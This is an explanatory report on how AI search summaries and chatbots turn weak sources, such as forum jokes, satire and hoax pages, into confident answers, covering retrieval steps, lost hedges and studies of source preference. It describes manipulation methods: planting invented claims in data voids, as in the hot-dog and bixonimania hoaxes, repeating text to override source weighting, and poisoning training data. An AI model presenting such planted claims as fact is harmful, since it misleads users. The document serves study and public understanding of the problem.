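# How AI systems turn low-credibility sources into authoritative-sounding answers

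## What is the problem, and how does it differ from an AI system making things up?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and search engines such as Google now answer many questions in prose, where users once got a list of web pages. The reply is written by a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, often drawing on pages fetched by a search. This report calls such a reply an AI answer, and calls it a search summary when a search engine places it above its links without the user requesting it. Google calls its search summaries AI Overviews.

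Some of the pages behind these answers are official documents or careful reporting, and others are jokes, rumours, advertisements or propaganda. The answer can read much the same either way. Laundering means restating a claim from a low-credibility source in a way that hides the signs of its weakness from the reader.

### A rumour about a heater

In an invented example, someone with the username vanman_dave posts on a forum for camper-van owners in March 2022: "mate at a dealer reckons the Brisk 2 heater leaks carbon monoxide on low, no idea if true lol". Another member replies that the alarm next to their own Brisk 2 has not gone off in two winters. Someone else asks where the dealer heard it and never gets a reply. Anyone who reads the thread knows roughly how seriously to take the claim. It is worth asking about, and perhaps a reason to buy an alarm.

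Four years later, a woman who has just bought a second-hand van types the heater's name and "carbon monoxide" into a search engine. The thread comes third in a plain list of links, below the manufacturer's manual and a magazine review. Without reading the replies, she can see the forum's name, the date, and a title with two question marks.

Now suppose a search summary above those links reads, "The Brisk 2 heater can leak carbon monoxide at low settings." The summary leaves out who made the claim, where he posted it, and the fact that he was repeating a friend's remark. It also drops "no idea if true lol," so the claim now reads as a statement of fact. She cannot tell that the claim is four years old, or that the only owner who offered any evidence disagreed.

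The rumour that the heater leaks may still be right, in which case the summary was useful to her. Even a true claim can be laundered, because laundering requires only that the reader can no longer judge how far to trust it.

### What counts as laundering

Three conditions have to hold together:

1. The claim comes from a low-credibility source, meaning one with a poor record of accuracy or one that offers no good reason to trust it on the point at issue.
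2. An AI answer repeats the claim.
3. The reader of the answer cannot see the weakness.

An answer that read "an anonymous forum user passed on this rumour in 2022, and another owner disputed it" would repeat the claim without laundering it.

The requirement that the reader cannot see the source's weakness is the least firm part of the definition, because search summaries usually include links. A small label names the forum, and the reader can click through to see the rest. But many people do not click. In the six-country survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of respondents said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) used records of behaviour and found that people whose Google results included a summary followed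 links less often than people whose results did not. That comparison alone cannot show that the summaries were the cause, because Google displays them only for some kinds of question. A randomized experiment avoids this problem. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, the experiment covered 1,065 people using the Chrome browser on desktop computers, and the summaries reduced their clicks on ordinary links to outside sites by 39.8%, with no measurable change in how satisfied they were. Links therefore let suspicious readers discover the weakness but do little for other readers, because the wording of a laundered answer gives them no reason to be suspicious.

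### Fabrication, bad citations and bad links

Fabrication, which most people call hallucination, is a false statement that the model produced and that appears in no source. If nobody had ever posted about the Brisk 2 and the summary had still included a leak warning, that would be fabrication. The woman with the van could not tell the difference from the sentence she read. The people who build the system need to, because the usual check for fabrication misses laundering. It compares the answer with the cited pages and flags anything they don't contain. The leak is in vanman_dave's post, so the warning passes as a supported claim, meaning one that the cited pages contain, even though such a claim can still be false.

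Google ran into this problem within days of launching AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. One summary suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, advice that came from an old forum post. According to PPC Land, Liz Reid, then head of Google Search, blamed that month's errors on misinterpreted queries, misread nuance and data voids, and denied that the model had hallucinated. Google had an obvious interest in that explanation, but it holds for the glue advice, at least, because the post exists. The explanation answers the charge of fabrication, but it also comes close to admitting that AI Overviews made a low-credibility source sound authoritative.

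A data void is a subject on which little reliable material exists online, so a search finds whatever somebody happens to have published. The imaginary heater is an example, since if no laboratory has tested the heater for leaks, the forum thread may be almost all there is. The user's wording can make the problem worse. If the heater is in fact sound, "Why does the Brisk 2 leak carbon monoxide?" contains a false premise, which is an untrue assumption built into a question. A search on those words will tend to favour pages based on the same assumption.

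A citation that does not support its claim is a different fault. Suppose the warning about the heater linked to the manufacturer's manual, and the manual contained nothing about leaks. Readers who clicked the link would find the mismatch, but the rest would credit the manufacturer with a warning it never gave. This fault can occur alongside laundering, and the combination is worse than either alone. If the model takes the claim from the forum but links to the manual, even a conscientious reader cannot trace the claim back to vanman_dave.

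A search engine also doesn't launder a bad page merely by listing it. Some readers may take a high position as an endorsement, so listing can do harm, but they can still see the site's name and the competing results. Google's older featured snippets fall between a search listing and an AI Overview. Google extracts a snippet word for word from a single page, as PPC Land explains, so a snippet of the forum post would have kept the "lol". An AI Overview is new text that draws on several pages.

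### Answers from training and answers from retrieved pages

A language model can answer from what it learned in training or from pages a search has just returned. A claim loses its context at a different point in each case.

During training, a model processes enormous quantities of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. After training on a forum post, for example, the model may be a little more likely to follow "the Brisk 2 heater can leak" with "carbon monoxide", but it mostly doesn't keep the text as a document it could look up. The forum's name and the date of the post may also leave traces, but nothing ties them firmly to the claim when a user later asks about the heater.

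Retrieval is the step in which a system searches for pages and adds their text to the question before the language model writes an answer. The model still predicts tokens, but the pages now strongly affect which tokens are probable. *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence* (Negreiro, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes AI Overviews as a combination of a large language model and a system that retrieves information. Google also uses a technique it calls query fan-out, in which, according to PPC Land, the system searches for related subtopics as well as the question itself. A query about the heater might set off separate searches for its manual, its reviews and its faults. To be eligible as a source, a page only has to be in Google's index and able to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, so a forum thread can qualify as easily as a manual,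 though ranking still decides which pages come up.

When a model retrieves a page, the text it receives may include the username, the date and the "lol". If the text includes these details and the answer doesn't, the model left them out when it wrote the answer. A researcher can find such omissions by comparing the answer with the page, which makes this form of laundering much easier to study than the form that occurs when a model answers from training alone. In that case, outsiders can rarely show which page a claim came from, or whether it came from any page, so laundering is hard to distinguish from fabrication.

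### Rating a site and judging a claim

Researchers measuring how often AI answers rely on weak sources soon have thousands of links, too many to read, so they often use domain ratings, which score the credibility of whole websites. At NewsGuard, for example, journalists review news sites and award up to 100 points for practices such as correcting errors and disclosing their owners. Researchers can match every link in a large set of answers to a score, then compare chatbots with each other or with ordinary search.

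A site's rating describes how reliable it usually is, but a single claim can be more or less reliable than the rating suggests. If a respected newspaper reports that police are looking into a rumour, an answer that leaves out the police and states the rumour as fact has laundered it from a high-scoring domain. Good newspapers also print opinion columns, advertisements laid out to look like articles, and quotations from people who are lying. A site with a very poor record on vaccines may still give the right date for an election, and a forum member who repairs heaters for a living may know more about the Brisk 2 than the magazine's reviewer does.

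Domain ratings work worst on user-generated content, meaning the posts, comments and videos that a platform publishes without editorial review. A single score for Reddit or YouTube would have to cover both the repairman and vanman_dave. The ratings are therefore adequate for averages over many links, but they are poor evidence of whether a particular answer launders a particular claim.

### Older forms of laundering

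The underlying problem is much older than language models. Journalists and intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when information seems to come from several independent sources but actually comes from one. The standard example is the forged documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, which misled several governments in 2002. Intelligence services circulated reports based on the same forgeries, and each report seemed to confirm the others.

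In 2012 the communication scholar Adam Klein used the phrase "information laundering" to describe how material from racist websites reached a wider public. He argued that search engines, social networks, news and political commentary gave the material a legitimacy it could not have earned where it started. In *Information Laundering and Globalized Media*, Arjomand compares the way "dirty information" from intelligence services and fake-news profiteers travels through the media to money laundering. Criminals put dirty money through phony transactions until its origin looks respectable, and the complexity and opacity of the world economy hide the trail. The metaphor fits AI answers imperfectly because it suggests a culprit. Some people do plant material for AI systems to find, but vanman_dave had no such plan, and nobody at the search company meant to promote his post.

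In 2008 Dylan Breves, an American student, added to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that it is also called the Brazilian aardvark. Breves had made the name up as a prank. Newspapers copied it, and Wikipedia later cited one of their articles as a source for the name. AI can create the same feedback loop when someone publishes AI-written text, a search retrieves it, and further AI answers use it as evidence. This is related to the information cascade, in which people follow earlier statements instead of their own evidence, so that repetition stops adding information.

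All of these older routes needed people. A reporter had to copy the aardvark claim and an editor had to let it through, and either could have checked it. An AI system can turn a claim from a forum thread into a confident sentence in a few seconds, with no editor involved. The answer goes to one reader, and often there is no public copy for anyone else to correct.

### How many people see search summaries

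In an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 77% of US adults said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and another 9% were not sure how often they see them (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The share who said they see them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59%. Eddy cautions that summaries may have become more common, people may have become better at noticing them, or both.

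*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57% of survey respondents across nine countries had seen or engaged with an AI search answer in the previous week. The Reuters Institute found 54% a year earlier, but across only six countries, so the difference does not establish a trend. Deliberate use of AI to get information has clearly grown. Simon reports that 38% of respondents had used it this way in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024.

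Google's own figures are larger still. In *I/O 2026*, his May address to the company's developer conference, chief executive Pichai (2026) said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and that AI Mode, a separate conversational form of Google search, had more than a billion. Fortune (2026) also printed the 2.5 billion figure, but it relied on Google for the number, so it isn't independent confirmation. AI Overviews reached France, the last large holdout, in July 2026.

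Estimates of how often a search produces a summary vary. PPC Land cites a measurement by the marketing-data firm Semrush that found AI Overviews on about 13% of results pages, and adds that the figure has since climbed unevenly. Negreiro cites a market analysis that put it at about 60% of informational queries. These two figures are closer than they look, because the second leaves out the many searches that only seek a particular website or a shop. None of these figures measures how many summaries rest on weak sources, but they do show that summaries are now common, including for people who are trying to be careful. Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, reports that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true.

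## How does a doubtful page become a confident answer?

An AI system that answers from the web works in five steps. It turns the question into several searches, retrieves and ranks pages, picks passages from them, uses a language model to write an answer from the passages, and attaches links. Each step can remove details that would have warned a reader of the original page.

Two errors from May 2024 make the steps easier to follow because outsiders know both the source page and the resulting answer. The glue advice, to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" as quoted by Fortune (2024), came from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. The other error, an AI Overview on eating rocks, began "Eating the right rocks can be good for you" and apparently drew on an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google dealt with both errors in 2024 and has changed the system since,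 so they show how the process can fail but not how often it fails now. Google also explained them only in outline, so parts of the account below are inference.

### The question becomes several searches

In its guide for website owners, Google illustrates query fan-out with a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The extra searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". OpenAI says ChatGPT similarly rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to search providers.

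An AI system can find a page by running a search the user never typed. Suppose a firm that sells herbicides publishes an article ranking them. The article is a fair result for "best herbicides for lawns", but someone who only wanted to know what to do about weeds would discount it in a list of links, because the title shows that it is a sales pitch. Once the system has blended the article with three gardening pages into one answer, the reader may not be able to tell which sentence came from the firm.

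Fan-out may also lead a system to search for topics with few good sources. A 2025 US court opinion on remedies in an antitrust case Google lost (reproduced in edited form in Picker, 2025) describes what the industry calls the "80-20 problem". A company can build an index that answers 80% of queries in the short to medium term, but the other 20% require very specific and often obscure sources. Good pages exist for a general question about van heaters, but one of the narrower searches it sets off, about one fault in one model, may find only a forum thread. Google presents fan-out as a way to find better pages, and it can be, since an extra search for the manual might find the sentence that refutes the rumour.

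The rocks question could go wrong without any rewriting. "How many rocks should I eat?" implies that the answer is more than zero, and hardly anyone who knows better has written on the subject. Google acknowledges a milder form of this problem in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), noting that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may produce different responses.

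### Some page always ranks first

Google uses its ordinary ranking systems to retrieve pages for AI answers, so this step does include judgments of quality. The antitrust opinion describes one such system, RankEmbed, a model that Google trained on search logs and human raters' scores for search results. It can find a suitable page even when the page lacks some of the user's words, and it particularly improved Google's answers to rare questions.

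Ranking only puts pages in order, though, so some page comes first even when all of them are poor. Google called the rocks question a data void in *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the May 2024 errors. Practically nobody had asked the question before screenshots of the answer spread, and few pages treated it seriously. A geological software company, which looks like a fair authority on rocks, had republished a satirical newspaper's piece on the subject, and the AI Overview used that copy.

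A person scanning the list of results might have noticed how few and odd the pages were. Someone reading a summary gets no such hint, because a paragraph based on one bad page looks much like one based on ten good pages.

A data void doesn't explain the pizza error well. As Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* pointed out, how to get cheese to stick to pizza is a straightforward question, and Google's older search handled it fine. Good pages existed, so something other than scarcity let the joke into the answer. In its post, Google gives only a general explanation, that forums are often a good source of first-hand information but sometimes give bad advice.

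### A passage leaves its page

A language model rarely needs a whole page, and Google says only that its systems review "the specific information" from the pages they retrieve. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) describes a common way to select a passage, which the researchers used to imitate such systems. A program strips the page to plain text and divides it into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, each starting 256 tokens after the previous one. A second model turns the question and each window into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts on similar subjects. The program scores each window by multiplying its list by the question's list, entry by entry, and adding up the products. It then gives the highest-scoring window to the language model.

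That score measures how closely a text's subject matches the question's. A joke about sticking cheese to pizza with glue matches as closely as sincere advice would, and more closely than a long recipe that doesn't mention slippery cheese until its ninth paragraph. If Google's method worked at all like this one, the joke had an advantage because it was short and on topic.

The model doesn't see anything outside the window. On a forum, that can include replies that correct or mock a claim. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* traced some of the odd answers of May 2024 to decade-old comments meant as spoofs. A visitor to the thread could have judged them by the date and the surrounding jokes. Wan and colleagues also left out the web address, the publication date and the page headings. A commercial system has to keep the address to attach a link, but it need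 not give the address to the model that writes the answer.

### Which passage the answer follows

Retrieved passages often disagree, and the model must then follow one, report both, or decline to answer. To create such conflicts, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gathered real pages on both sides through Google search. They then gave models pairs of paragraphs, one for "yes" and one for "no", and instructed them to answer from those texts alone. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairs in which the model's answer agreed with it, so agreement in six of eight pairs is a win rate of 75%. They tested each pair in both orders because the order of passages can change a model's answer. The version of the test for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

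For every model except GPT-4, how close a paragraph's embedding was to the question's strongly predicted its win rate. Readability and range of vocabulary did not predict win rate. The researchers then edited the paragraphs and compared the effects with those of a dummy edit, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective barely changed the win rate or lowered it. Adding a first line identifying the question the text was about, without any new evidence, raised it substantially.

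So a passage's closeness to the question, which gets it selected, also helped it win. However, the models tested date from 2023, and GPT-4, the strongest of them, was the exception to this pattern. The models also didn't see the web addresses, so the test couldn't show whether they would have favoured a health agency over a blog.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put the sources back in. They took fictional people, buildings and companies, so that nothing a model had learned in training could settle the matter, and built 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. They first recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer with no source named. Then they attributed one table to, say, an invented government registry and the other to an invented social media user, and measured the change:

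source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

If naming the registry as the source for A raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.62, the source preference would be 0.12. Averaging this difference over thousands of pairs isolates the effect of the label.

All 13 models in the study gave more weight to a table with a source than to one marked as having none. Eleven favoured both kinds of institution (governments and newspapers) over both kinds of individual (private persons and social media users), and the combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. This is fairly good news for anyone worried about laundering, because a source label that survives the earlier steps usually moves the answer in the direction a cautious reader would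 choose.

Repetition easily overcame the models' preference for the government's version. When the researchers printed the social media user's table twice, under the same username, all 13 models switched to the user's version. The average shift was 30 percentage points, nearly as large as the 34 points when two different users each had a table. Naming both users above a single table moved the models by only about 6 points. Repeated text therefore caused almost all of the shift, and the number of people vouching for the claim had very little effect. A retrieval system that returns five copies of one rumour from five websites creates a similar situation, although Google's guide advises site owners to reduce duplicate content. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

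Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source type, the models showed the same preference as when answering questions, but more strongly. In 38, they showed the opposite preference. Wan and colleagues had found a wider gap when they asked models to rate how convincing paragraphs were from 1 to 5. The ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models sided with in their answers. A chatbot may therefore judge a website sensibly when a user asks, but still ignore that judgment when writing an answer.

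In a further test, the models could choose "Can't be answered", which was correct because nothing in the tables settled the conflict. Seven of the 13 models assigned that option an average probability below 4%. All 13 are open-weight models from 2024 or 2025, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and they chose a single option without step-by-step reasoning. Stronger current systems may do better on all of these measures.

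A source label can also mislead. Khan and colleagues (2026), whom Schuster and colleagues cite, found that AI agents systematically prefer some news, academic and shopping sources over others. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) examined how models that process both images and text respond to eight news outlets, and warns that someone could exploit a model's response to a brand to launder content.

### The same test in medicine

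In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and colleagues tested on a much larger scale how the setting of a false claim affects whether models accept it. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that they put more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, asking whether a text contained false medical information. The models accepted the falsehood in 46.1% of cases when it appeared in a hospital discharge note and in about 8.9% when it came from Reddit.

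According to *Can Medical AI Lie?* from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, the team used three separate sets of material: real discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths already circulating on Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One of the altered notes advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. Some accounts instead treat the results as purely an effect of style. Science-Based Medicine describes the researchers as phrasing "the same false claims" in two ways.

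A popular myth has usually attracted rebuttals, which may well be in a model's training data, while nobody has had reason to rebut an invented line in a hospital note. That difference, rather than tone, could explain some of the gap between 46% and 9%. Across all the study's material, Science-Based Medicine gives a baseline acceptance rate of 32%, which rose only to 35% when the prompt added that a senior clinician endorsed the claim. An explicit appeal to popularity lowered acceptance, by almost 20 points according to Dennstädt. If sounding official were the whole explanation, the senior clinician's endorsement should have made a bigger difference.

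The models also varied widely. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false statements overall, and some small models accepted more than 60%. The task also differed from summarizing search results. The researchers encouraged the models to be suspicious by asking them to look for errors, which few people do when they type a question into a search box.

### The hedges go

Even when the right passage wins, the model still has to put it into new words, and qualifications are easy to drop. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. If c stands for the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the change made by a rewrite is

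δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain. The researchers define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero.

Researchers took 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or a similar marker. Five models paraphrased each sentence and also adapted it for a wider audience, putting the scientific findings in the style of the *New York Times* and the radiology sentences in plain words for patients. A sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its rewrite, both unlabeled, and picked the one that sounded more certain.

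Paraphrasing alone changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model. When rewriting them as news, the two worst performers, versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, changed the certainty of about 75%. Most of the models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiologist had listed a chronic lung disease as one possible cause of extra space behind a patient's breastbone, but the paraphrase attributed the space to the disease.

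Repeated paraphrasing made the medical results worse. When Claude 4.5 paraphrased its own paraphrases, the share of sentences that had become more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

When 129 people judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with one another only weakly, so "sounds more certain" is an imprecise measure. However, GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human verdict better than a typical individual did. Random disagreement would also push the results about equally in both directions, but they lean towards certainty. People do this too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 30% of human-written findings were stated more strongly when the media reported them. The studies used different measures, so the two percentages do not show that models are worse than journalists.

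Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee studied a related loss in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). Summaries can drop the words that limit a finding to the people or conditions in the study, so that "the drug reduced pain in 40 men over 60" becomes "the drug reduces pain". Peters and Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries by ten models and found that most models generalized more broadly than the original texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such generalizations.

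When a system changes a source's "may" to "is", part of the cause seems to be the style it imitates. Belem and colleagues noticed that the models that scored highest on news rewriting wrote in the style of science reporting, with openings like "Scientists have" and verbs like "discovered". The model that distorted least, GPT-5.4 nano, mostly kept the researchers' own "We find". Training for helpfulness probably contributes too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models favour being helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty.

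A search summary is more constrained than a paraphrase because it has to be short and make several pages read as one. The glue answer kept none of the joke's tone, and "about 1/8 cup" and "non-toxic" made the advice sound like a tested recipe.

### The links confirm that a page contains the claim

Google attaches links to pages that support the information in an answer. *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, now part of Google's documentation for site owners, covers how the company chooses those pages, how it checks answers and links for accuracy, and what owners can do about a wrong attribution. According to Google's 2025 account, the principle behind the checks is that AI Overviews should show only information that high-quality web results support. The account also says that Google demands more reliable sources for subjects such as health and money, where a mistake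 can do serious damage.

Google also uses reinforcement learning for AI Mode, its conversational search. This kind of training makes outputs more probable if they score highly, and here statements score higher when they are likely to be accurate and the retrieved material supports them. This goes further than checking an answer against its links, because a statement could match its source and still score low for accuracy. It is harder to say how well this works for a claim that no other source addresses, since there is little to check the claim against.

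The cited page supported the rocks answer. Google wrote that the AI Overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only websites that dealt with the question. But readers could not tell from the link that the page was a joke, and the name of a geological software firm next to the answer probably made the joke harder to spot.

Google has since made links more informative. Its *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, from May 2026, shows an answer about renewing a passport in which a pop-up preview gives the linked page's title and publisher, here the US State Department. Readers can therefore see the source's name without leaving the answer. The name is most useful when the publisher is a single official body, and much less useful when it is Reddit, where many different people write the posts.

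### What Google changed

After the May 2024 errors, Google announced more than a dozen technical changes, most of which act at the start of the process. The company improved its detection of nonsensical questions so that they would not trigger a summary, and it limited the use of satire. It restricted user-generated content in answers where that content could lead to misleading advice. It also tightened the conditions for showing summaries on health, and said it already aimed not to show them for hard news.

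Google argued that many of the most alarming screenshots were fakes, including ones about leaving dogs in hot cars and smoking in pregnancy. According to its own tests, AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, and it found content policy violations in fewer than one in seven million distinct queries with an AI Overview. That last figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it doesn't measure how often answers were wrong without breaking the policy.

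In June 2024, within weeks of the original mistake, 9to5Google reported that a search for how much glue to add to pizza had again produced an AI Overview with an amount, this time drawn from news articles about the mistake. A featured snippet had used the same information. The journalists had repeated the advice because it was ridiculous, but that context was lost when a system took the sentence out of its article. A filter against forums and satire would not have caught it, because the source was now a news site. Google appears to have switched off the summary for that query soon afterwards.

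In its current guide for site owners, Google confirms that AI answers can still draw on forum discussions, as well as blogs and videos, and it encourages first-hand accounts. For many practical questions, such as whether a heater rattles at night, an owner's post is the best published evidence. But the system must tell a sincere owner from a joker or an advertiser, and several people showed in 2026 that an invented page could still get through. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes".

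### The slower route, through training data

A model can also repeat a claim without searching for it, if the claim was in its training data. In a *Nature Medicine* study described by NYU Langone, researchers added medical misinformation to a model's training data. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical output. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* adds that corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks, so an ordinary test of medical knowledge might not reveal the problem.

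In a training set of a trillion tokens, one part in 100,000 is ten million tokens, enough to fill dozens of novels. An organised campaign could produce that much text, but a single Reddit joke falls far short of it. When a system answers by retrieval, however, the same joke can supply the whole answer if the system selects it.

The two routes also work at different speeds. A search system can start using a page soon after it enters the index and can stop using it just as quickly, as Google did with the glue. A claim in the training data only takes effect when the developer trains and releases a new model. After that, deleting the original page doesn't remove the claim from the model, and the model doesn't store it as a single sentence that the developer could delete.

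Training also affects how a model treats the pages it retrieves. A model trained on many rebuttals of a popular health myth has some basis for rejecting the myth when a search returns it. But the training data contains no rebuttal of a claim made up last week, so the retrieved page may be the model's only information about it.

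## How can one person's invention reach AI answers?

A data void occurs when a search has only a few relevant pages, so whoever writes the next one can largely decide what the search returns. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in May 2018. As Golebiewski and boyd (2018) explain in *Data Voids*, a search for "basketball" draws on an almost endless supply of pages, while a random string of letters matches none. Many rare searches fall between these extremes.

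The researchers' example was Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. Most of the first page of results came from weather, property and directory sites that automatically produce a page for every town in the country. So few people searched Bing for the name in February 2018 that the researchers thought the searches were probably their own. They judged that anyone who wrote new pages about the town could reach the first page of results fairly easily.

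Giving more weight to a site's quality doesn't necessarily keep a hoax from ranking first. Suppose a search engine scores each page by multiplying its relevance to the question by the quality of its site, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A hoax on an obscure site might have a relevance of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1, for a score of 0.09. On a well-covered subject, it would rank far below an encyclopedia article that scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. But if only the hoax mentions the subject, the encyclopedia's nearest article may have a relevance of 0.05 and a score of 0.045, so the hoax ranks first. Real ranking systems are far more complicated, but they have the same problem. A minimum score would exclude the hoax, but also sincere posts on obscure sites, such as one about a heater fault that nobody else has described.

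Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, breaks the chance that an AI answer cites a page into three parts:

P(cited) = P(system searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved)

On a popular subject, getting a page retrieved is a serious obstacle. Martinez found good evidence that changes to a page can affect how an answer uses it after retrieval, but found no technique that reliably got pages retrieved across different systems over time. In a data void, where the page has no competitors, this obstacle mostly disappears. The system is also likely to search, since its training data contains nothing on the subject.

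In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single web page could get an invented claim into AI answers. They invented 56 harmless claims on subjects with little or no existing coverage, such as the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about these subjects in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. The pages turned up in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the invented material that the answers cited or used came with any warning.

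Fifteen of the pages were on new sites that search engines had little chance of finding. The rate for the other pages was 42.3%, which implies that the fifteen almost never appeared. A skeptical question helped slightly. Neither the user's tone nor the choice of system made a large difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest ones.

### A hot-dog champion within a day

The best-known hoax of this kind dates from February 2026. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, had heard from Lily Ray, a search consultant, that companies were planting claims in AI answers by publishing articles about themselves. He tested this by posting an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first, above real reporters who had given him permission and others he had made up. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT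 to Become the World's Best Anything*, his article credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, which does not exist.

Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews reproduced his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though Gizmodo points out that it may have been slower to pick it up. A day is far too short to train and release a new model, so Google and ChatGPT must have picked up the claim through retrieval.

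Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but the chatbot she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. He suspects that his version won because more pages carried it, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was false. His explanation is a guess, but it fits what Schuster and colleagues found about repetition. Google's glue advice had similarly reappeared after journalists made fun of it.

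Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview stated that no prominent ones were known for it. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking of famous technology reporters. After further questions, its answer included Germain's title, described it as misleading or humorous, and linked to his page and to later coverage of the hoax. The companies may have changed something, or the coverage may have filled the data void with pages explaining the hoax.

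Germain had also invented several traffic police officers famous for their hula-hooping. During his Scientific American interview, the host searched for them, and Google's AI Overview presented "Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland" and another officer in Miami as real. If Google had fixed the hot-dog answer by then, the fix did not cover the invented officers.

### A disease from a paper that said it was made up

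Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in language models. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in *Nature*, says they published two blog posts and two preprints, meaning papers that no other scientists have reviewed.

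The preprints contained several signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", one paper stated that it was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. By April 2024, according to *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were responses to questions about discolored eyelids that never mentioned the invented name.

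In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström gives a milder account of what happened when she asked about symptoms. When she described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and said she spent a lot of time in front of a screen. A patient with an ordinary complaint would probably have stopped asking before then.

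People missed the warnings too. Three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org. The journal later retracted their paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real, because a reviewed journal now mentioned it. She couldn't observe this inside the models, but the effect is plausible in a system that favors respectable sources.

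She designed the project around training data, particularly Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use. The dates suggest that the chatbots' answers came at least partly from retrieval. Developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model, yet the chatbots were describing bixonimania within a few months of its invention. Copilot also searches the web through Bing. Retrieval might also explain why the chatbots missed the jokes, if the model received only a passage about symptoms from the middle of a preprint.

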